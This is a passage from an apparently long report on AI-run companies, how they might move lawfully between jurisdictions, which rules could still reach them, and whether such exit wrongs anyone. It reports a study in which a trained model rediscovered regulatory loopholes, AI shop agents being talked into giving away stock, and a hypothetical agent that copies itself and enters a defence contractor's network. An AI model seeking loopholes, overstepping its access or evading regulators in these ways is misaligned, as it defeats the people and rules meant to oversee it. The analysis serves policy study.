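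Errors in a company's own records could also mislead its AI manager. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into tax cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models gave the same answer as they had without the contradiction in 63 to 76 percent of cases, without flagging a problem. The same models caught 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions when asked only to check the facts. Whoever sets up the AI manager can therefore fix much of the problem by adding a separate fact check.

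An AI manager might also look for loopholes without being told to. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 32 simulated rule systems from real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They trained a model to raise its score under these rules without mentioning loopholes, and it rediscovered 61 percent of them. Sampling many answers from the model before this training uncovered 54 percent, so the training explains only part of the result. The loopholes were also public knowledge and may have been in the model's pretraining data. Even so, the result poses a difficulty for anti-avoidance rules that depend on purpose, because an owner could honestly say that she only asked for higher profits.

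Results from other countries' tax systems are mixed. *TaxPraBen* (2026), which tested models on Chinese tax practice, found that every model struggled with reasoning tasks. Jurisdictional arbitrage depends on comparing several countries' laws, which none of these experiments required a model to do.

Governments can use the same abilities. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype that searches for loopholes so that legislators can close them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their strategies to researchers at the US tax authority and published only five.

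### The record of AI-run businesses

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic reported that the first version lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. A later version with better tools did much better commercially but still made legal mistakes. It offered someone a job at less than California's minimum wage, and it was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says that in a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the system into giving away its whole stock.

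Andon Labs, the startup that worked with Anthropic on these trials, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It also ordered too many candles (Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026) and left the shop short of staff on a busy weekend. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely (KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). The shop lost about $13,000 early on, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

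In August, when the shop had yet to make a profit, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its records for the policy and reassess the employee. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

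Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. It is also a single shop, and selling candles to passers-by may be harder for an AI system than selling software online. More importantly, the shop relied on a human-run company for nearly all of its legal ties. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff.

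### What still ties an AI-run entity down

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, think AI systems may soon be able to cover their own costs, but acknowledge limited evidence of any doing so over long periods. They also note that AI agents have trouble using ordinary banks because they are not natural persons. Halyard avoids part of this problem because it is a company, but its bank must still identify the people behind it and can refuse a customer whose management it does not understand.

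Halyard also depends on computing suppliers. Its data centre operator can end their contract, and so can the company that provides the AI model if Halyard rents one. Either would probably act faster than a court. Halyard could arrange replacements, but they would have their own conditions.

Some businesses need a licence that software cannot hold. In Germany, for example, generally only licensed people and firms may give tax advice as a business. Halyard can sell bookkeeping software there, but its AI system could not simply start advising customers on reducing their tax.

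Exit taxes reduce the value of fast decisions. Singapore has no exit tax, so Halyard can leave without owing one if it is resident there. But a German or French company that moved its software copyright abroad would usually owe tax on the copyright's gain in value. A young firm may owe little, but a successful one would have to revalue the copyright for each such move and might have to defend the figure to a tax inspector.

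Courts can also disregard a structure that does not match the facts, as the British tribunal did with the Bermuda company. They need evidence to do so, and an AI-run firm that logged every decision might leave more of it than a human-run firm. It is harder to say what a court should do when the log shows that software made the decisions without a person.

### Demonstrated and inferred risks

The legal gaps exist, and human-run firms such as Apple have already used some of them. In experiments, AI models have found loopholes in simulated rules and sometimes devised workable tax strategies.

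The rest is inference, because none of the experiments shows an AI system comparing several countries' laws, setting up a structure across them and keeping it lawful as the rules change. In the shop trials, people chose the legal structure and signed for it. A firm without human managers that moves lawfully between jurisdictions is still hypothetical. Cheaper arbitrage for ordinary firms is likely to come sooner, because it only requires a model that can draft a plan for a human lawyer to check.

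## Which rules could reach an AI-run entity wherever it is registered?

A rule can reach an AI-run entity wherever it is registered if the rule applies to something the entity needs and cannot easily replace. The main candidates are customers, money, computing, a recognised identity and a human who answers for the entity. A rule about customers can work if one large market adopts it, but many more states would have to adopt rules about computing or identity for them to work.

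### Customers

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU, even if the provider is outside the EU. Halyard, the hypothetical bookkeeping firm, sells AI software to German customers, so the Act would cover it wherever it is registered.

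The Act would impose few duties on Halyard, though. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness, and it doesn't list bookkeeping as high-risk. Halyard would mainly have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. The Act regulates AI systems rather than companies, so it doesn't require a human to run Halyard.

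Foreign providers of high-risk systems and of most general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers regulators' questions. If the provider breaks its duties, the representative must resign and notify the regulators. EU data protection law already had a similar requirement. In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and phone numbers, €525,000 for having no EU representative.

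Little enforcement of the AI Act had taken place by late 2026. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until that August, and governments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. No published decision appears to have tested the Act against a provider with no presence in Europe. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that AI agents complicate the division of work between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay action.

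The data protection cases suggest how such a test might go. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search service to police. French, Greek, Italian and Dutch regulators imposed more than €95 million in penalties on it between 2022 and 2024. It has no European office and does not appear to have paid, and American courts do not ordinarily collect foreign governments' fines. But in 2021 the Swedish regulator fined Sweden's own police for using the service, and the police could not avoid the fine. A regulator that cannot reach a foreign seller can often penalise its business customers instead. This wouldn't work as well against Halyard's private customers, because the regulator is supposed to protect them.

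An AI-run entity would most likely avoid a rule based on its customers' location by selling through a local reseller with few assets, or by leaving the market. Leaving at least protects the people in that market.

### Do large markets export their rules?

The law professor Anu Bradford argued in 2012 that the EU regulates much of the world by regulating its own market. She called this the Brussels effect. Companies that want European customers must follow EU rules, and they often apply them everywhere because it is cheaper to make a single version of a product. The effect is strongest for rules about consumers, who rarely move to escape regulation, and weakest for rules about capital, which moves easily. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung concluded in 2022 that parts of the AI Act would probably have this effect, especially on large American technology companies.

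The argument depends on separate versions being expensive. Software firms can often divide their markets cheaply, as Facebook did in 2018 when it moved its non-European users to American terms. In 2024 Apple and Meta each held back AI products from the EU while selling or releasing them elsewhere. An AI-run firm could probably maintain a different version for each country at even lower cost. A separate criticism, from Marco Almada and Anca Radu (2024), is that the AI Act relies on product safety law, which protects fundamental rights poorly, so countries that copy it may import its weaknesses.

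EU rules therefore seem likely to protect Halyard's customers in Germany but not those in Brazil.

### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of firms. It would check whether each country's civilian AI rules and their enforcement met agreed minimum standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which would make it easier for countries with leading AI firms to protect trade secrets.

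Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also ban exports of specialised chips to them. The organisation could make enforcing both bans a condition of certification, so a member that stopped enforcing them would risk losing its own access to the other members' markets. Punishing violators would then be the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it, rather than to impose it as they ordinarily do.

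The proposal borrows from international bodies for aviation, shipping and finance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that all three monitor whether countries adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. Aviation is probably the closest precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines, however safe they were, could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones until September 2023.

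The AI used in a supply chain is harder to trace than an aeroplane. A German importer of Vietnamese furniture may not know which AI system planned the factory's production, and a customs officer would know even less. So many businesses now use AI that a strict import ban could cover most of a country's exports. Members might be willing to impose such a ban on a small state but not on China. The easiest way to evade it would be to send the product through a certified country that did not check where the AI used to make it came from.

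In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and attract others through trade. No government has yet set it up.

### Money

A government can also order banks and card companies to stop paying a firm it cannot reach. In 2006, the US Congress barred offshore gambling sites from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and required payment companies to block those payments. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that earned most of its revenue from Americans, lost more than half its market value in a day and left the American market.

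PokerStars, based on the Isle of Man, stayed in the US market. Prosecutors alleged in 2011 that it and two competitors had deceived banks by disguising payments as purchases from fake online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. PokerStars settled for $731 million the next year. The payment ban was enough to remove PartyGaming, which wanted to stay within the law, but stopping PokerStars took another five years and a criminal investigation. This is encouraging for the problem of lawful exit, because an AI-run entity that obeys every applicable law would leave, as PartyGaming did.

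Payment records can also help governments find a firm. Since 2024, payment companies in the EU have had to report anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter from EU customers. The reports go into a central database that tax authorities use to look for unpaid value added tax. If Halyard had not registered for the tax, the authorities would probably find out from its customers' payments.

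An AI-run entity could try to avoid such rules by using cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues note that some services already sell AI model access and computing for cryptocurrency, and argue that regulation based on location or legal entity may be less effective against software that covers its own costs. But a bookkeeping firm's customers mostly want to pay in euros. Dollar stablecoins, which are digital tokens backed with dollars, are also issued by companies. A 2025 American law, due to take full effect by January 2027, requires these companies to be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order, though bitcoin has no issuer that could receive such an order.

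### Computing

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that companies that rent out computing power identify their customers, as banks do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) treats these companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models. The department had not finalized the rule by the end of 2025.

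American limits on advanced chips show why such checks matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says the United States began restricting sales to China in October 2022 and later extended the limits to other places from which chips might reach China. The rules covered chip exports, so a Chinese company could often lawfully rent the same chips in a third country. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asian data centres.

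The *Wall Street Journal* described one such case in June 2025. Four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives of training data, to use about 300 servers that their employer had rented. The employer had previously rented through a Singapore subsidiary, but when checks in Singapore became stricter, it set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent. A cloud provider that checked only the customer's registration would have seen a Malaysian firm.

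Rules about training would miss most AI-run companies, which only need to run a model that someone else has trained. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppose Halyard runs a model with 100 billion parameters for 30,000 customers and processes a billion tokens (word fragments) a day. At about two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations a day, so Halyard would need about 137 years to perform 10²⁵.

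Companies that supply the models may have more control over Halyard than those that supply the chips. In June 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, an AI company facing new American export restrictions could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off the affected models for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. A firm that depended on that model would have lost access wherever it was registered, as would thousands of firms that the government had no reason to stop. Halyard could protect itself by downloading an open model and running it on its own servers.

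### Identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving AI agents an identity that outsiders can check. In its hypothetical example, a householder asks an AI agent to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these agents has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility.

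They distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects an AI system's act to a human, such as the householder, whom a court might hold liable. Thick identification picks out the agent itself, meaning a lasting set of AI systems that pursue the same goals. They think the law needs thick identification because owners cannot foresee or prevent everything their agents do. A penalty can influence the behaviour of the agent that caused the harm only if it falls on that agent.

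Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work as follows:

1. The human owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. Any change of ownership takes effect only once the public register records it.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. It can use the key to sign contracts and payments for the A-corp, or to give other AI systems narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100.
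3. A bank or supplier checks each signature against the public register before it deals with the A-corp. If the AI system lacks authority for that transaction, the check fails.
4. If an AI system uses a valid key to do harm, the A-corp answers for it and cannot claim that the system exceeded its instructions. The owners ordinarily lose no more than their investment.

This covers thin identification fairly directly. For thick identification, the proposal relies on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. Whatever its goals, an AI agent needs resources, particularly computing. If those resources belong to an A-corp, the AI manager has reason to protect them and to share control only with systems that have the same goals. An A-corp that shares control carelessly will waste its money and fail, so those that survive should act like single agents. They should also respond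 to fines, even if none of the AI systems inside them aims to obey the law.

The thesis assumes more competence than the AI shopkeepers in Anthropic's trials showed. It also has a problem specific to jurisdictional arbitrage, because a manager that protects its resources from fines has the same reason to protect them from taxes and capital requirements, and moving to a more lenient jurisdiction may be the cheapest way to do both.

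Finance has a working precedent for the register. Since 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to obtain a corporate client's legal entity identifier, a standard 20-character code, before trading on the client's behalf. Companies from almost anywhere can get one. The rule works because investment firms can lose their licences if they break it.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian cannot choose which AI-operated vehicle hits her, and a money launderer prefers not to know whom he is dealing with. They would eventually require AI agents to register before they take significant actions, and require businesses to check that the agents are registered. The rules would not burden humans who act for themselves, so the most likely way to evade them may be for an AI-run company to present itself as an ordinary one, with a human director who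 signs whatever the software produces.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, criticises Argentina's bill for omitting keys, a register and disclosure of owners. The bill would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, which the post calls "a label, not a leash". The post accepts that its proposed A-corp will eventually need international coordination, since one registered in Delaware might deal with firms in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day. It suggests that countries could recognise each other's A-corps if these met minimum standards, and that large countries could start alone.

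### A responsible human

A state could instead bar a company from doing business there unless a human or firm within the state's reach agreed to accept legal responsibility for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and other internet intermediaries from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative, whom regulators can hold liable if the company breaks the Act. Under a new EU product liability law, people harmed by defective software may also be able to sue the foreign maker's authorised representative. The law covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and allows compensation for injury, property damage and loss of private data.

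A representative may have no money to pay claims. Firms already sell representation to many foreign companies at once, and few could pay a large claim against a client. Making the representative personally liable might also fail to improve the client's behaviour if the representative has no control over the software.

Since the 1990s, American oil pollution law has required most large ships, wherever they are registered, to prove that they can pay for a spill before they use American ports. The proof usually comes from a guarantor whom the government can sue directly. An AI-run company could provide a similar guarantee whether or not it had human owners. The guarantor would want to know what the software might do, and could charge more or refuse if it did not understand the risk. However, guarantees cover only a limited amount, and a regulator setting that amount would have to guess how much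 harm a new kind of company could do.

### What governments have agreed

No binding international instrument deals specifically with AI-run entities. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds the states that ratify it. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and mainly governs how public authorities use AI. States have more freedom in how they apply it to private companies, and it contains no rule on who may run a company.

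An older treaty, the UN's 2005 convention on electronic contracts, makes AI-run business slightly easier. Under Article 12, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it and no human reviewed it. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries may copy. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes the system's actions to the person using the system, and that person could itself be an AI-run company.

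Most other agreements are voluntary, including the OECD's AI principles and the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Cooperation on enforcement is also at an early stage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries' AI governance, treats a signed memorandum or joint statement with another country as one indicator of cross-border capacity. Such a document need not require either country to freeze an account or hand over a company's records.

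### One hold-out state

Suppose Halyard moves its charter to Maro, an invented state that sells registrations, never asks who runs a company, and ignores foreign regulators. How much this helps Halyard depends on what each rule applies to.

| Basis of the rule | States that must cooperate | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | One large market | Harm to people outside that market |
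| Certification | A few large economies | A firm whose only tie to Maro is its charter |
| Money | The United States and the EU | Payments in cryptocurrency that nobody can freeze |
| Computing for training | The states that supply advanced chips and those that host them | Use of models already released |
| Computing for everyday use | Nearly every state with data centres | Firms that run open models on their own servers |
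| Identity | One large market for sales there; most trading states for wider coverage | AI-run companies that pose as ordinary ones |
| A responsible human or guarantor | One large market | Losses above the guarantee |

These numbers are rough judgements. They are small where what the entity needs is concentrated in a few places. The minimum tax backstop, for example, relies on countries where a group has staff and property. Germany can restrict Halyard's sales without Maro's consent.

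Certification could miss Halyard. Trager and colleagues would restrict products containing AI from uncertified countries, but Maro has no AI industry, and Halyard's model might come from the United States and run in Iceland, both certified. To cover Halyard, the standards would have to include how countries register companies as well as how they regulate AI.

Maro would be a bigger problem if it also offered data centres and a bank. An AI-run company could then keep its charter, software and savings there, and other states could reach it only when it bought or sold something abroad. If the company published Germans' home addresses for free on a website like Locatefamily.com, Germany would have no sales to restrict. It could order internet providers to block the site, but people elsewhere could still read it.

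A large country that held out would be much harder to deal with than Maro. The United States charters companies without asking who owns them, and it has the world's largest AI firms and an enormous consumer market. The EU could still impose its rules on American companies that sell in Europe, but Washington could retaliate, and a threat of retaliation was enough to win American groups an exemption from the minimum tax backstop.

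## Does leaving a jurisdiction lawfully wrong anyone?

A firm that lawfully leaves a jurisdiction does not wrong anyone just by leaving. But its departure can wrong people it has injured and not compensated, or people who keep funding services it still uses. Guarantees and market-access rules prevent some of this, but they have gaps, and a firm that uses a gap may owe people something even if it breaks no law.

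### The argument from permissible acts

A moral constraint is a rule against a kind of act, and it holds even where breaking it would do some good. The case for lawful exit can start from this idea:

1. Moral constraints forbid certain kinds of act, such as lying, stealing, breaking promises and harming people.
2. Lawful exit is not an act of any of these kinds.
3. So lawful exit violates no moral constraint.

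The argument fits Mr and Mrs Bryde well. When they registered Centros in England to avoid the Danish capital rule, they took nobody's property and broke no promise.

One weakness of this argument is that an act can belong to several kinds at once. Driving out of a car park is not a kind of wrongdoing, but a driver who does it after knocking down a cyclist is also abandoning an injured person. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who is pumping water into a house and, in doing so, poisoning the people inside. Similarly, a company that files papers to move its charter may also be putting its money out of its victims' reach. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that exit is not wrong in itself.

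The list of constraints may also be incomplete. Many philosophers would add a duty to do one's share in a scheme one benefits from. Others reject the whole approach and would judge a departure by whether it did more harm than good overall, which depends on the facts of each case.

### Consent

In Plato's *Crito*, an Athenian court has sentenced Socrates to death and his friend Crito urges him to escape. Socrates imagines the laws of Athens objecting that any Athenian who comes of age and dislikes the city may take his property and go wherever he likes, but anyone who stays after seeing how the city works has in effect agreed to obey it. They add that Socrates had seventy years to leave and could have proposed exile at his trial, so escaping now would break his agreement.

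Plato's *Crito* favours lawful exit, since Socrates' agreement to obey the laws of Athens binds him only because he was free to leave. The wrong it condemns is running from a judgment after a lifetime of accepting the system that produced it.

Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads tacitly consents to its laws. The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who sells the land may join another commonwealth. Only someone who has expressly agreed to become a member remains a subject permanently.

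Registering a company looks like express agreement to a jurisdiction's law, but that law usually includes a procedure for leaving, so a company that follows the procedure breaks no promise. On Locke's view, though, a company that moves its charter from Germany to Malta and keeps a warehouse in Hamburg still owes obedience to German law there, because it still uses German territory.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that most people have no real choice about where they live. A peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages cannot easily leave. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he would drown if he left. Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, adds that few residents know that staying is supposed to count as consent.

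These objections matter much less for companies, whose founders can compare charters in advance and move later for a fee. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. A company that shops for a charter is in much the same position. Hume also noted that rulers expect and depend on such a person's allegiance much less than a native's. Being able to leave easily makes a company's consent more genuine, but it also makes the resulting obligation easy to end. An AI-run firm that reviewed its charter every day would consent about as fully as anyone can, but each consent would last only until the next review.

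### Fair play

*The Principle of Fair Play* (Simmons, 1979) traces the modern form of this principle to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Hart wrote in 1955 that when people limit their liberty under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls added in 1964 that the scheme must be just, and that a person owes a share only after accepting its benefits. He had in mind schemes where one person can stop contributing and still enjoy the results. Taxation is like this, since the roads stay open if one firm stops paying.

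Nozick (1974) objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people cannot put someone in their debt by doing him a favour he never requested. In his example, 364 neighbours run a public address system, and each gives up one day a year to play records and tell stories. After 138 days it is the turn of a man who has sometimes opened his window to listen. Nozick denies that the man must take his turn, because the man may prefer going without the whole year's entertainment to giving up a day.

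Simmons distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting one. If a mad doctor kidnaps a man and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer, the man has received a benefit without accepting it. Someone who wanted the benefit, or made an effort to get it, has usually accepted it. A company that advertises in Germany, ships goods on German roads and sues late payers in German courts has plainly made an effort, so Nozick's neighbour is a poor model for it.

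A better defence for the company is that the law defines its share and it has paid that share in full. Another of Simmons's examples suggests a reply. A community agrees not to water lawns in the evening so that the water pressure stays up. Simmons thinks a member who waters anyway acts unfairly, even if the pressure would not have dropped. If the rule covered only gardens registered in the village, a household could register its garden in the next village and keep watering in the evening from the same pipes. It would be obeying the rule as written, but its neighbours could reasonably complain.

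Whether a real firm resembles this household depends on which rule it escaped. The Danish capital rule did not fund anything the Brydes kept using. Tarn, the hypothetical maker of insulin pumps, still sells to hospitals and relies on courts that its tax would help fund, so the complaint against it is much stronger.

### Harm to people left behind

An unpaid supplier, a retired worker with a pension and a neighbour with a polluted well can have claims against a firm whether or not it has paid its taxes. Even Nozick, who wanted a minimal state, thought that those who profit from pollution should compensate those who suffer from it. He also asked how anyone could be free to impose risks on others without the means to compensate them. He noted that ordinary lawsuits don't work where the harm is spread thinly. If a polluter costs every American 20 cents, the total is large but nobody will sue.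 A firm's move abroad makes suing it more expensive, so even people with larger losses may give up.

People can lose something without being wronged. When a factory closes, its workers lose their jobs and the local café loses customers. The firm owes its workers their wages, notice and pensions, but it ordinarily has no duty to them to stay for ever. The town has a stronger complaint if it built a road or gave a subsidy in return for a promise of jobs.

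James Hardie, an Australian building materials company that had made asbestos products for decades, shows how a departure can endanger claims. In February 2001 it transferred the subsidiaries responsible to a separate foundation with A$293 million for victims. That October, with a court's approval, it made a Dutch company the group's parent. The Netherlands had no treaty with Australia on enforcing civil judgments. By 2004 actuaries estimated that the claims would cost more than A$1.5 billion. After a public inquiry, the company agreed to finance a new compensation fund. Courts later held that directors had approved a misleading statement that the foundation had enough money.

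The statement was wrong because it was misleading, but the victims would have had grounds for complaint even without it. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so many future victims did not know in 2001 that they would have a claim. Unlike a bank, they therefore could not have asked for a guarantee.

### If every firm did the same

Kant proposed in 1785 that people should act only on a policy they could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay fails this test, because nobody would lend if everyone did that.

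Moving a charter often passes the test of whether a firm could will that every firm do the same. Most large American companies already have Delaware charters, and commerce would continue if the rest joined them. Avoiding tax is more doubtful. If every firm shifted its profits to countries with no corporate tax, other governments would have to tax something else or spend less. A firm that wants public services to continue and counts on other firms to pay for them could not will this. But a firm content with a world in which governments taxed only sales and wages could will it consistently.

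The test also condemns too much if it considers only the results of everyone doing the same. Everyone would starve if all farmers quit, yet a farmer may become a teacher. Hume thought that a prince could justly stop his subjects from leaving if so many wanted to go that the country would empty. That is a reason to restrict emigration once too many people are leaving, but it does not show that the first emigrant did wrong. Universalisation condemns a firm mainly when its plan depends on others not copying it, which is also the objection from fair play.

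### Complicity in a lax rule

A firm might also share responsibility for what its new home state does. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong if they intentionally take part in it, even if their part makes no difference to the result. He discusses the bombing of Dresden, where each airman's bombs added almost nothing to the firestorm.

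A person can be complicit only if there is a wrong to take part in. England wronged no one by letting founders start a company with little capital, so the Brydes were not complicit. But a ship registry that certifies broken lifeboats wrongs the crew, and an owner who pays for the certificate shares the blame.

States that keep taxes low to attract foreign profits are a harder case. An ordinary firm that registers in one is among thousands that do so and has no shared plan with the government. A firm that lobbied for the low rate, or whose lawyers drafted the statute, bears much more responsibility.

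### What skilled emigrants owe

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. In *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain*, Blake and Brock (2016) summarise their disagreement over doctors and nurses who leave poor countries for rich ones. In 2000 Ghana trained 250 nurses and lost 500 to emigration. In 2002 Malawi lost 75 nurses, 12 percent of those living in the country, to Britain alone.

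Gillian Brock thinks that a poor state may sometimes require a few years of public service or repayment before a professional leaves. The state's citizens paid for the professional's training out of a small budget and need educated people to maintain their institutions. In her view, the state must be legitimate and reasonably responsible, and the delay must be short.

Michael Blake agrees that the losses are troubling but rejects restrictions on leaving. He expects them to be ineffective, since they may make fewer people want the training. He also thinks they are unfair, because they put the burden of correcting global injustice on a few people who did little to cause it. His main objection is that a liberal state may govern people while they are in its territory but has no right to insist that they stay.

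Under Blake's position, emigrants can still owe something to the country they leave. In *Debating Brain Drain*, a review of the book in which the two first set out their views, Jason (2016) notes that Blake separates a right to leave from a right to renounce one's obligations. The United States already separates the two by taxing its citizens wherever they live. Blake (2016) also distinguishes having a moral duty from being answerable to the state for it. For example, people should give to charity and consider the environmental effects of their lunch, but it does not follow that police should make them.

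In *Expanding the Brain Drain Debate*, Carens thinks the two authors have no important disagreement of principle and wants more attention to what skilled people owe the communities that raised them. In *Emigration in a Time of Cholera*, Oberman argues that a state may restrict emigration in an emergency to prevent severe harm. Governments already restrict the movement of money in emergencies. Iceland limited transfers abroad after its banks failed in 2008 and kept most of the limits until 2017.

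Brock's argument transfers to companies more easily than Blake's. Taxpayers have also invested in a firm that grew out of publicly funded research, and a repayment condition would cost its owners money without confining anyone. Blake's objection to holding people in a territory does not apply directly to a corporate charter. His point about fairness still applies, because a state could be wrong to make one departing firm pay for a problem that many others caused.

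### Tax competition and self-determination

The political philosopher Peter Dietsch argues in *Catching Capital* (2015) that tax competition undermines fiscal self-determination, which is a political community's ability to decide how large its public budget is and how much to redistribute. Danish voters may want to tax profits heavily and spend the money on schools, but they lose that option if profits leave whenever the rate goes up. Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018.

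Under Dietsch's membership principle, people and companies should pay tax in the states where they benefit from public services and infrastructure. He also argues that a state's tax policy is unjust if the state adopts it strategically, to draw tax base from abroad, and it reduces other states' self-determination overall. To tell whether a policy is strategic, he asks whether the state would still want it if it attracted no tax base from abroad.

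Tarn breaks the membership principle when it pays royalties to a subsidiary in a haven, because the haven contributes almost nothing to the business. If Tarn built a real factory there, it would be a member and could properly pay tax there, although the haven's government might still be at fault for setting the tax rate that attracted Tarn.

Critics can reply that the haven's voters have a right to self-determination too. Dietsch answers that sovereignty includes duties to other states, much as one person's liberty has to be compatible with everyone else's. Another objection is that competition usefully restrains governments that would otherwise tax as much as they could, as Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Power to Tax* (1980). A small poor country may also have little besides low taxes to offer investors.

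Brennan and Buchanan's argument is persuasive where a government wastes money and its citizens cannot vote it out. It is less persuasive in Denmark, where voters chose the taxes and can change them. But Dietsch's theory gives limited guidance to a single firm. A firm that voluntarily paid more tax would lose business to rivals and restore very little of any state's self-determination. This is partly why Dietsch wants an international tax organisation to enforce his principles.

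### Do firms owe more than compliance?

The philosopher Joseph Heath gives firms a more direct duty in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that society lets firms pursue profit because competition usually directs resources to where people value them most. This works only under certain conditions, such as that prices include the costs production imposes on outsiders and that buyers know what they are getting. Regulation is meant to secure these conditions, but legislators cannot foresee every case. Heath therefore argues that managers should not make money from market failures that the law has missed.

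Suppose a paint factory moves across a border because the neighbouring country has not yet restricted a toxic solvent. On Heath's view, the move is wrong if the factory saves money by making local people ill. A firm that moves because the other country processes permits faster does nothing wrong, because it exploits no market failure.

Tax fits less well, because a profits tax exists mainly to raise money. But Heath expects firms to compete through price and quality. A firm that undercuts an equally efficient rival only because it has a subsidiary in Bermuda wins customers without serving them better.

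The opposing view is that a firm owes the public only compliance with the law. The American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that "nobody owes any public duty to pay more than the law demands". Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that managers who spend on social aims are spending other people's money, in effect imposing taxes without having been elected. Compliance is also easier to check than fairness, and a firm that holds itself to a higher standard may lose to one that doesn't.

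These are good reasons to doubt that managers should decide how much tax would be fair. They are weaker reasons for letting a manager use a gap in the rules to poison people, because recognising that as wrong takes no special political judgement. Friedman himself expected firms to respect ethical custom as well as law, but an AI manager would respect ethical custom only if someone had designed it to.

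### Four departures

A nurse whom Malawi trained at public expense takes a job in Leeds. A furniture maker in Lyon pays everyone it owes, moves its whole business to Porto and stops selling in France. A software company moves its charter and copyright from Germany to a country with no corporate tax but keeps its German customers. A chemical company moves its charter and its cash abroad a month before it would have to pay for polluted wells.

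| Constraint | Nurse | Furniture maker | Software company | Chemical company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Kept, unless she promised to serve | Kept | Kept, if it still obeys German law on its German business | Kept towards the state; perhaps broken towards lenders |
| Fair play | Possibly a debt for her training | Kept, if it paid its share while there | Broken, if it still uses what the tax pays for | Broken, if the public pays for the clean-up |
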